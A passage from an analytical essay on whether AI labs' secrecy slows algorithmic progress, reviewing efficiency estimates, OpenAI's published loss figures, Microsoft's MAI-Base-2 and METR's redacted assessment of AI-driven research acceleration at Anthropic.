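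follower: C₀ × (gₕ × gₐ)ᵗ

frontier: C₀ × (gₕ × gₐ × gᵢ)ᵗ

C₀ is their effective compute at the start, gₕ is yearly growth from cheaper hardware, gₐ is growth from better methods and data, and gᵢ is growth in the frontier developer's spending. The ratio between the two keeps increasing, but the difference in performance may still disappear.

A follower's chance of catching up with the frontier model depends on whether the measure of performance has an upper limit. No model can score more than 100 per cent on a test, so the follower can catch up once the frontier model is close to that score. The length of the longest task a model can complete may have no upper limit, so the frontier model can keep its lead on that measure. The same two models can therefore converge on one measure and diverge on another. For example, both may eventually succeed at nearly all one-hour tasks while only the frontier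 model can manage tasks that take months.

In these formulas, everyone benefits equally from better methods. If labs keep some improvements secret, the follower's gₐ falls. As a hypothetical example of how much this could matter, suppose hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and a follower needs 1,000 times its present effective compute to reach some fixed capability.

| Yearly improvement in the follower's methods | Time to reach the capability |
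|---|---|
| 3x | 4.8 years |
| 1.5x | 9.3 years |
| None | 20.5 years |

The follower reaches that level in every case, but in the last case only because hardware gets cheaper. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* also finds that on measures with an upper limit, the performance gap grows before it shrinks, so the gap may widen for years even between developers that eventually converge.

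## What do measured rates of progress show?

Measurements of algorithmic progress have so far shown no slowdown. Estimates for the years since 2023 are mostly higher than those for earlier years. But the studies measure different things and have very wide error ranges, and research inputs have grown fast enough to hide a large slowdown caused by secrecy.

### Estimates before and after the labs became secretive

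One of the first estimates came from an OpenAI paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019, an improvement of about 1.7x a year.

Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, an improvement of 2.8x a year. Their 90 per cent interval for the halving time is about 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to an improvement of between 1.5x and 64x a year.

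The study also estimated separate rates of progress before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020, to check whether progress had changed speed. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, and the paper warns that the test could miss smaller changes. GPT-4 came out in the last year of the data, so the study provides almost no evidence about the secretive period.

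For later years, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a central estimate of 6x a year. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, first used 1,324 test scores to put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. On this scale, a model's score on a test depends on the difference between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. They then related capability to compute:

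C = k · ln F + b

C is the model's capability, F its training compute, k the benefit of extra compute, and b the quality of the model's methods and data. To estimate k, the team compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe. They then used k to calculate b for every model whose compute was known, and measured how fast b rose at the frontier. It rose by 0.297 a year, and k was 0.168, so the yearly compute multiplier was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x.

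The estimate ranges from 1x to 50x, mainly because k is so uncertain. The team had enough data on only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The Llama 2 family implies progress of 4x a year and the Llama 3.1 family 20x. The best-known estimate of recent progress at the frontier therefore depends heavily on what one open-weight developer disclosed.

MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress between 2023 and 2025 is much higher, at 16x to about 60x a year. It tracks the least training compute that any model had used to reach each level of performance. The lower figure is the median across performance levels, and the higher one is an average that gives more weight to levels with more data. As a check, MIRI compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on tests despite using about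 a tenth of the training compute. But it also wrote much longer answers, which made it more expensive to use.

A critic objected that MIRI's result depended on inefficient reference models. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and xAI's Grok 3 are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker methods. If such a model is the first to reach some level, the next model to reach it will look like a huge advance even if its methods are ordinary. MIRI then excluded both models, which reduced the weighted average to 44x and left the median at 16x. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause of the high figures, but still thought the figures were too high, partly because newer developers tune their models more closely to popular tests.

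| Study | Years | What had to be matched | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy in recognising images | 1.7x | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Accuracy in predicting text | 2.8x | 1.5–64x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | About 2023–2025 | Capability across many tests | 6x | 1–50x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most efficient models | About 2023–2025 | Capability across many tests | 9x | 3–40x |
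| MIRI | 2023–2025 | An average of ten tests | 16x or 60x | 2–200x |

MIRI's range is its author's overall judgement, based partly on other evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more cautious estimate of 2x to 6x a year.

### Why the estimates don't form one series

The studies in the table use different definitions as well as covering different years, so the faster progress further down the table may not mean that algorithmic progress sped up as labs became more secretive.

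The older estimates for language models cover only pretraining. The newer ones use tests on which better post-training, including training for reasoning, also raises scores. A reasoning model does more computation each time someone uses it, and none of these estimates include that computation. Some of the apparent gain in training efficiency therefore comes from shifting computation from training to use.

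The estimates also depend on whether they include distilled models, which learned from stronger ones. MIRI includes them, on the grounds that this is how developers really catch up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to leave them out of its main estimate, because the compute used to train the stronger model isn't counted in the distilled model's total. Developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so it can be hard to tell which models are distilled.

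The estimated rate of progress can depend more on the method than on the years chosen. When *Rosetta Stone* measured catch-up directly, much as MIRI did, its estimates from the same models ranged from 2x to 400x a year. It treats this approach as less reliable and reports it in an appendix. All these methods also assume that a compute multiplier is the same at every scale, although some gains, such as the transformer's advantage, grow with compute.

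A slowdown of plausible size would not show up in such data. If secrecy cut the rate of progress by 29 per cent, a field that would otherwise have improved 3x a year would improve about 2.2x instead. Both figures fall within nearly every range in the table.

### Capability has risen faster since 2024

Capability is easier to track than efficiency, because test scores are public even when compute is not. *Rosetta Stone* finds that the rate at which the best models' capability rose nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.352 units a year to 0.689. Epoch AI uses the same method, with a different scale, for its Capabilities Index. *Rosetta Stone* notes that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found a similar change in the length of tasks that models can complete. That length had been doubling every seven months, and in 2024 it may have begun to double every four.

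The statistical evidence for the change is weaker than it looks. When the team ran the same procedure on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it falsely detected a speed-up 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend using the procedure alongside other evidence to flag possible changes.

At the central value of k, the earlier slope corresponds to effective compute growing about eightfold a year and the later slope to about 60-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about 5x a year. If the acceleration is real and that rate applied throughout, better methods contributed about 1.6x a year before April 2024 and 12x a year after it. These figures are at least as uncertain as k, and they count the extra computation that reasoning models do when answering as if it were more efficient training. Even so, they show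 no sign that methods improved more slowly after the labs stopped publishing.

The timing also fits reasoning models as the cause, since every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was one. OpenAI developed the first reasoning model in secret, and rivals matched it within months of its release. The acceleration therefore shows that a secretive field can make a large advance and spread it quickly, but it doesn't show whether an open field would have made the advance sooner.

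### How growing research inputs could hide a slowdown

In the growth equation introduced earlier, the speed of discovery depends on research inputs raised to the power λ, which allows for crowding. If λ is 0.5 and secrecy halves effective research inputs, the speed of discovery falls to 0.5^0.5, or 71 per cent, of what it was, which is the 29 per cent slowdown in the earlier example.

If labs also double their staff and experimental compute, effective inputs and the speed of discovery return to their old levels, so an observer sees no slowdown. If labs instead quadruple their inputs, the observer sees progress speed up by 41 per cent, but an open field with the same inputs would have doubled its speed.

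| Actual research inputs | Speed if the field stays open | Speed if secrecy halves effective inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Doubled | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Quadrupled | 2.00 | 1.41 |

For simplicity, these figures ignore how earlier discoveries affect the difficulty of making new ones. If improvements get harder to find, some of the growth in inputs is needed just to keep progress steady, so less is left to hide any slowdown from secrecy.

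Inputs have grown about as fast as this example requires. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of two- to threefold a year for staff and 3.3-fold for AI chips, which means labs double their inputs in seven to 12 months. This growth could therefore have hidden a halving of effective inputs within a year.

Public figures on labs' experimental compute are much patchier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI analyst's estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. According to another estimate in the article, serving users took 44 per cent of its compute, which would leave a little over half for training and experiments. These estimates cover one company at one point in time, so they can't show how quickly experimental compute grew or whether growth sped up when labs published less.

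If measured progress had slowed after 2023, that wouldn't have proved that secrecy was to blame, since researchers might have been running out of easy improvements. Separating these effects would require knowing how much progress to expect from a given amount of research, and the estimates of λ for AI are too uncertain for that.

### Separating compute, shared methods and secrets

Mertens and colleagues tried to measure the value of labs' secrets directly, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with this regression:

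ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 · log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

In this formula, y is the model's score, adjusted for guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds of y, used because no model can score above 100 per cent. Ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. The last three terms stand for shared progress, each developer's own advantage and whatever is specific to the model.

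A term's compute multiplier is 10 raised to the power of the term divided by 0.789. The term for the last period, from July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692, so shared progress since the first period was equivalent to 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5x, more compute. That is about 3.5x a year, measured from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last.

This figure is far less stable than it sounds. The same calculation on the regression's results for narrower groups of models gives very different answers:

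| Models included | Number | Shared progress |
|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 7.5x |
| Main developers | 122 | 2.2x |
| Main developers, models with less compute | 61 | 1.7x |
| Main developers, models with more compute | 61 | 51x |

In the full sample, the estimate of shared progress reached about 7.8x in the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, and then stopped rising. This is the clearest apparent sign of a slowdown in any of these studies, and it comes a year or so after the GPT-4 report. But the margin of error is large enough that substantial progress may have continued, and the estimate for the main developers kept rising. The analysis also leaves out reasoning models, the most important new development of the last period.

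The main companies got from 2.3 to about 61 times as much out of the same compute as small developers did, with DeepSeek at the bottom of this range and Microsoft and Nvidia at the top. Across all models, differences between companies accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 32 per cent for compute. In some narrower groups of models, differences between companies accounted for up to 34 per cent.

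The study is least informative about the companies whose secrets matter most here. Its results imply an advantage of about 10x for OpenAI and 9x for Anthropic, but the 95 per cent interval for OpenAI runs from roughly 0.2x to 550x. Two features of the regression could also hide the effects of secrecy. First, it gives each company a single, fixed advantage for the whole period, so if a lab discovers something new and keeps it secret, the gain ends up mostly in the unexplained remainder for its later models, where nobody can distinguish it from luck or specialisation. Second, it counts secret methods that several labs find separately as shared progress.

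Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute. They broke down the improvement from Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, to GPT-4.5, the best in the last, and did the same for the smallest models from the main developers that could score at least 15 per cent. The compute needed to reach that score fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

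| Source of the change in log-odds | Best models: 30.2% to 84.6% | Smallest models: 16.6% to 18.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |

If this is right, secrecy matters more for small, cheap models than for the best ones. Shared methods and private advantages contributed about equally to improvements in small models. For the best models, extra compute alone was more than enough to explain the improvement.

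However, the frontier result depends on compute figures that are probably too high. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's size, so the study uses an outside estimate equivalent to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The analyst quoted by Transformer says a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. A run four times as large would need at least 800,000 chips to finish in the same time, and OpenAI owned only about 500,000 when GPT-4.5 came out. An overestimate would also explain why GPT-4.5 looks so inefficient, with −1.3 attributed to the individual model. If its true compute were a tenth of the estimate, about 0.8 would move from compute to the individual model, and compute would still be the largest factor, but by a smaller margin.

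Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models that relied on this source of estimates, and compute remained the main factor. But the best of those remaining was DeepSeek-V3, and they put its training compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. The standard formula gives the larger figure if one counts all of V3's 671 billion parameters, rather than the 37 billion that process each token. If they calculated it that way, the study overstates the role of compute and greatly understates DeepSeek's efficiency, which would help explain why a company known for efficient methods came last.

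*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives methods a much larger role. On its scale, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods and data could have supplied more than half of that (0.3 units) with no increase in compute. Its data include reasoning models and run until late 2025, so the two studies may disagree partly because the sources of progress changed. The share of frontier progress that secrecy could affect is therefore uncertain.

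### OpenAI's internal figures

Most of these problems arise because outsiders must rely on public test scores and guesses about compute. In November 2026 OpenAI published some of its internal figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Companies usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki wanted AI companies to agree on a common measure of progress and eventually to set limits based on it.

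The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss, which shows how well a pretrained model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged over all tokens, so lower is better. OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of its own computer code. Assuming natural logarithms, a model with a loss of 0.99 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 per cent, and one with a loss of 0.76 gave it about 47 per cent.

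| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 |
| Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 |
| An OpenAI model that solved open problems in mathematics | About 0.76 |
| Where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 |

These figures fell unevenly. According to thezvi, OpenAI's chart shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The loss began to fall with GPT-5.3, was much lower by GPT-6.2, and is lower again for OpenAI's next internal model. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

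The chart doesn't show whether secrecy slowed progress during the flat years or sped it up during the later drop, because a model's loss depends on both its compute and its methods, and OpenAI didn't publish the compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, so OpenAI may have spent some of the flat years reducing the compute its models needed instead of lowering their loss. That would count as algorithmic progress even though the curve stayed flat.

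OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to AI systems automating research, although such systems have already helped design its latest models. If so, the company's research inputs grew a great deal while it kept its methods secret. With inputs growing that much, a slowdown caused by secrecy could go unnoticed.

There are also doubts about the measurements:

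- OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. thezvi notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The loss is an average per token, so it can change when the tokens do.
- The sample of held-out text is small, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out.
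- OpenAI says that GPT-2 and GPT-3 can't be compared fairly on code, because of what it trained them on.
- Google DeepMind researchers point out that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.
- The measure misses most of the benefit of reasoning, as Pachocki acknowledges.

He also mentions a more basic obstacle: some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss can never reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Suppose the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.5. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 then removes 37 per cent of the avoidable loss. If the lowest possible loss is 0.7, the same drop removes 71 per cent. Without knowing the lowest possible loss, outsiders couldn't convert the figures into a compute multiplier even if OpenAI disclosed its compute.

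Other leading labs could help by publishing their own curves. thezvi has called on Anthropic and Google to do so, but he thinks securities law may make this hard for Anthropic until mid-December because it only recently listed its shares. He also quotes Nathan Calvin, who suspects, without inside knowledge, that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contains similar figures.

### Did Microsoft get there independently?

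Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, replied to OpenAI that MAI-Base-2 had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Labs usually can't compare losses directly, because they split text into different tokens and use different test data. Here Microsoft used OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use its test data, so the two losses are comparable.

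Microsoft is OpenAI's long-standing partner and shareholder and has had unusual access to its technology, so its reaching this level is weaker evidence that secrecy doesn't hold rivals back for long than the same result from an independent lab would be. Under terms that OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft had rights to the "confidential methods used in the development of models and systems" through 2030, or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. According to The Decoder, that time limit didn't apply to Microsoft's rights to model architectures and weights.

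Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in April 2026 (Willison, 2026). Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, though no longer exclusively, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). Exame reports that Microsoft pretrained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 chips for 38 days between August and September 2026. By then, Microsoft had held legal rights to OpenAI's confidential methods for many months.

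Microsoft's right to see methods doesn't prove that the company used them, and it had other sources too. *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that when Microsoft released an earlier model in 2025, Suleyman said some of the techniques came from the open-source community. In *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Microsoft AI said that another model, announced in June 2026, had involved "zero distillation". That claim doesn't cover MAI-Base-2, and a company can avoid distillation while still using a partner's methods.

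The scores may match because one lab shared its unpublished methods with a partner under contract and kept them hidden from everyone else. The match therefore isn't evidence of independent discovery.

Microsoft also claims that MAI-Base-2's pretraining was four to 12 times as compute-efficient as that of DeepSeek's V4 Pro Base, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*. If compute efficiency improves 3x a year, DeepSeek's methods would be 1.3 to 2.3 years behind. That would suggest that open-weight developers are much further behind in methods than in overall capability, where their models trailed by four to six months in early 2026. So far, this estimate rests on Microsoft's own figures.

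## Does secrecy matter more once AI systems do much of the research?

Besides keeping individual training methods secret, a lab can deprive its rivals of a research tool by keeping its newest AI model to itself. Frontier labs now use their own models to write code, set up experiments and analyse data. Once a lab releases a model, researchers everywhere can use it for the same work, but until then it speeds up only its owner's research. A lab could therefore publish every method it finds and still pull ahead by releasing its models late.

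### How a withheld model widens the gap

Suppose two equally advanced labs are each making training three times more efficient every year. One of them builds a model that doubles the speed of research and keeps it internal for six months. In that time it makes what used to be a year's progress and its rival makes half that, so its methods end up about 1.7 times as efficient as its rival's. When it releases the model, the rival speeds up too. The efficiency gap then stays the same, but at the new pace it amounts to three months of progress instead of six.

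But labs keep building better models. In the next example, the owner's models double the speed of its research every year, and the owner releases each model after six months. The rival relies on those released models and learns nothing else from the owner.

| Time since the start | Owner's progress, in years at the old pace | Rival's progress | Owner's advantage in efficiency | Rival's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
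| 1 year | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5x | 2 months |
| 2 years | 4.3 | 3.1 | 3.7x | 4 months |
| 3 years | 10.1 | 7.2 | 24x | 5 months |

A fixed delay in releasing papers or models keeps the rest of the field a constant factor behind only if progress is steady. If AI keeps speeding up research, each month contains more progress than the last, so a rival that stays six months behind is behind by a larger factor every year. A short lag like the one Epoch AI measures for open-weight models would then be less reassuring than it looks.

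The effect is smaller for real labs than in the example. Rivals have good models of their own, and if ideas get harder to find, the owner's research won't keep doubling in speed. A company like Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from its newest models, would also lose sales if it withheld its best ones for long.

When a lab withholds a model, everyone else's methods improve more slowly than they would if the lab released it immediately. Withholding the model doesn't directly slow progress in the best methods known to anyone, because the lab itself is using it. But if others would have used the model to discover something the lab missed, that progress slows too.

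### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most detailed study of a lab's use of its own models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

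Anthropic showed METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, and historical data on how efficient its pretraining and reinforcement learning had become. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

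METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this judgement on test scores from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and on evidence the public can't see. Not everyone on the team agreed with it.

| Quantity | METR's estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Current rate of improvement, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2x | 1.3x to 3x |
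| Growth in test scores since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | 1.9x | 1.5x to 2.8x (95 per cent interval) |
| The same growth under other analysis choices | – | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| The same growth with models from all developers included | 1.4x | Not given |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80 per cent | Not given, but very uncertain |

The 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range is a better guide. METR says the lower figure of 1.4x may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to popular tests than other companies' models. The 1.4x figure doesn't measure how fast rivals are improving.

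METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors besides AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, and that AI had since become the main cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, the company would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. But this compares Anthropic with a lab that uses no AI at all, and every serious competitor uses some. If the tools available to a rival made it 1.4 times as fast, Anthropic's private advantage would be a factor of only about 1.2. METR's figures aren't enough to determine the size of that advantage, because METR studied only one company.

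### The models outsiders haven't seen

Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released when METR's report came out, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR calls them Models 2, 3 and 4. All three are better than any model the public has seen, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors).

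The first of the three had therefore been finished for at least three months. Safety tests and preparation for customers would have taken some of that time even if Anthropic had wanted to release it as soon as possible. Whatever the reason for such a delay, a model can speed up its owner's research in the meantime. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a chart of how much code employees write, which marks the date they got access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, separately from its release.

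The unreleased models also change what an outsider would conclude about the pace of progress. Anthropic's documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had reported an acceleration of 1.7x. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in speed. The newer internal models make that argument hard to defend.

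None of this measures how much the unreleased models add beyond what rivals can already buy or build. The closest measure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack. Employees using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Employees gave them with little thought, and someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run.

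Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain as very unlikely to be true. It interprets the claim strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost all AI assistance but its technical staff worked four times as fast.

METR's estimates also cover only well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. Many of Anthropic's tests are now too easy to show differences between its best models. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger. But METR may have underestimated the speedup from further automation. It saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project and it isn't confident in that conclusion.

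### Why Anthropic removed most of the evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the report that wasn't already public. According to METR, the company removed more than half of the evidence that had most influenced the study's conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors speed up.

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its speed within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy.

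These statements are evidence that Anthropic, a leading lab, believes its competitors would progress faster if they knew what it knows. Anthropic can compare its own methods with everything those competitors publish. Its belief conflicts with the view, discussed earlier, that closed labs have few important secrets left.

The statements are weaker evidence about how much faster the competitors would go. Redacting a passage does Anthropic very little harm, since mostly the reader loses out, so the company has reason to do it even if there is only a small chance that the passage would help anyone. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and its investors were unlikely to want it to give away an advantage. Labs can also misjudge what their rivals know. OpenAI reportedly assumed that its rivals had already learned to train reasoning models when they hadn't. Anthropic could be making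 the opposite mistake and hiding things its rivals have already worked out.

If Anthropic is right that the redacted information would speed up its competitors, secrecy slows the spread of useful research. But we can't tell from the redactions whether Anthropic would have spent as much on research if it had expected to publish the results.

Bot Mutiny lists intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the material Anthropic removed. Most of these sound like measurements rather than methods. But a rival that learned which bottleneck didn't matter could skip a series of expensive tests, even without learning how Anthropic trains its models. Labs disagree about how dangerous such information is, though. OpenAI published some of its internal loss figures the same month.

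### The cost to outside checking

The redacted estimates of algorithmic progress are close to the data needed to measure how fast methods improve inside a closed lab. METR has seen them, but nobody else can use them to check its conclusions or to compare Anthropic with an open developer. According to Brinsa, METR says readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Relying on the company's own account would be worse. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly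 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Whether progress has sped up by slightly less or slightly more than a factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Before reaching it, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues from the public evidence that Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but had no part in the study and hasn't seen the redacted material.

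Outside reviewers with access have also challenged a lab's account before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case that automated research posed little risk and found that the evidence didn't adequately support it. Its criticisms included a staff survey's small sample and the framing of the questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November study, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

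METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for this work. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to AI companies.

### Could AI agents work out the secrets anyway?

AI may also make secrets harder to keep. A rival lab that knows a result is possible could have AI agents implement and test dozens of guesses about how it was achieved. If running those agents becomes cheap enough, a method might stay secret for only a few weeks after other labs see what it can do.

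AI systems are already good at making training code run faster. Speed is easy to measure, so an agent can try thousands of changes and keep those that help. Anthropic regularly gives new models a piece of training code to speed up. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and the then unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. These are Anthropic's own unaudited figures, but they suggest that rivals may soon find it much easier to reproduce efficient training software, which used to spread slowly because skilled engineers took so long to write it.

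Data recipes and methods that work only in large runs are harder to rediscover, because each attempt needs a training run. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more of them. AI reduces the programming work, but each experiment still needs compute.

Suppose a rival has 20 guesses about how a secret method works and tests them one at a time. Each guess takes two days to program.

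| Length of each training test | Total time without AI | Total time if AI makes programming almost instant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 60 days | 20 days |
| 10 days | 240 days | 200 days |

AI shortens the search by two thirds when the tests are short, but by only a sixth when they are long. It could help more by choosing better guesses, but METR has found that AI so far can't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers reported early signs that this might change.

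Withholding a model also makes its owner's other secrets harder to reconstruct. Rivals have to search for them with older or weaker agents, and they may not know what to look for because they can't see what the withheld model does. AI-assisted reconstruction should therefore work best on the methods behind released models, and the most advanced labs would probably be best at it.

Even if labs could quickly reconstruct each other's secret findings, they would still be duplicating research. If several labs use similar AI systems to suggest ideas, they may also test more of the same ones.

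### Secrecy as a deliberate brake

McCandlish argues that speeding up other developers would worsen the risks that worry METR. If so, one benefit of secrecy is that it slows the spread of methods. Rethink Priorities had made a similar case, judging delayed publication an effective way to slow the spread of models like GPT-3. The argument is strongest for methods that would help many developers build dangerous systems before anyone knows how to make them safe.

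But secrecy slows only developers who don't know the secret methods. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while it was withholding its methods and best models and its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down. If the most advanced systems are the most dangerous, keeping methods from developers who are behind does little to delay the dangerous systems.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that a longer lead gives the leading lab more time to be careful. A lab that is three months ahead can pause for at most three months before a rival overtakes it, while a lab that is a year ahead can spend much longer on safety work. A longer lead slows dangerous progress only if the lab does pause. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would merely change who leads.

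One objection to restricting publication is that it favours whoever already leads. Followers lose access to the leader's methods, while the leader keeps its own and can still read whatever they publish. The leader also earns more by winning customers that the followers can't. A company that cared only about profit would make many of the same redactions as one that cared only about safety, so the redactions don't show which reason mattered more. Limits on how fast the leader improves its own models would slow it too, so they would be better evidence that it is concerned about the pace of AI.

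Secrecy can also hinder such limits, because labs that agreed to slow down together would need to check one another's pace. They would need measurements like the ones Anthropic removed from METR's report. One answer is to show these to an outsider that doesn't build AI models, such as a government body or an evaluator bound by confidentiality, which could check how fast a lab is moving without telling its competitors how to catch up. thezvi, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, argues that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full report.
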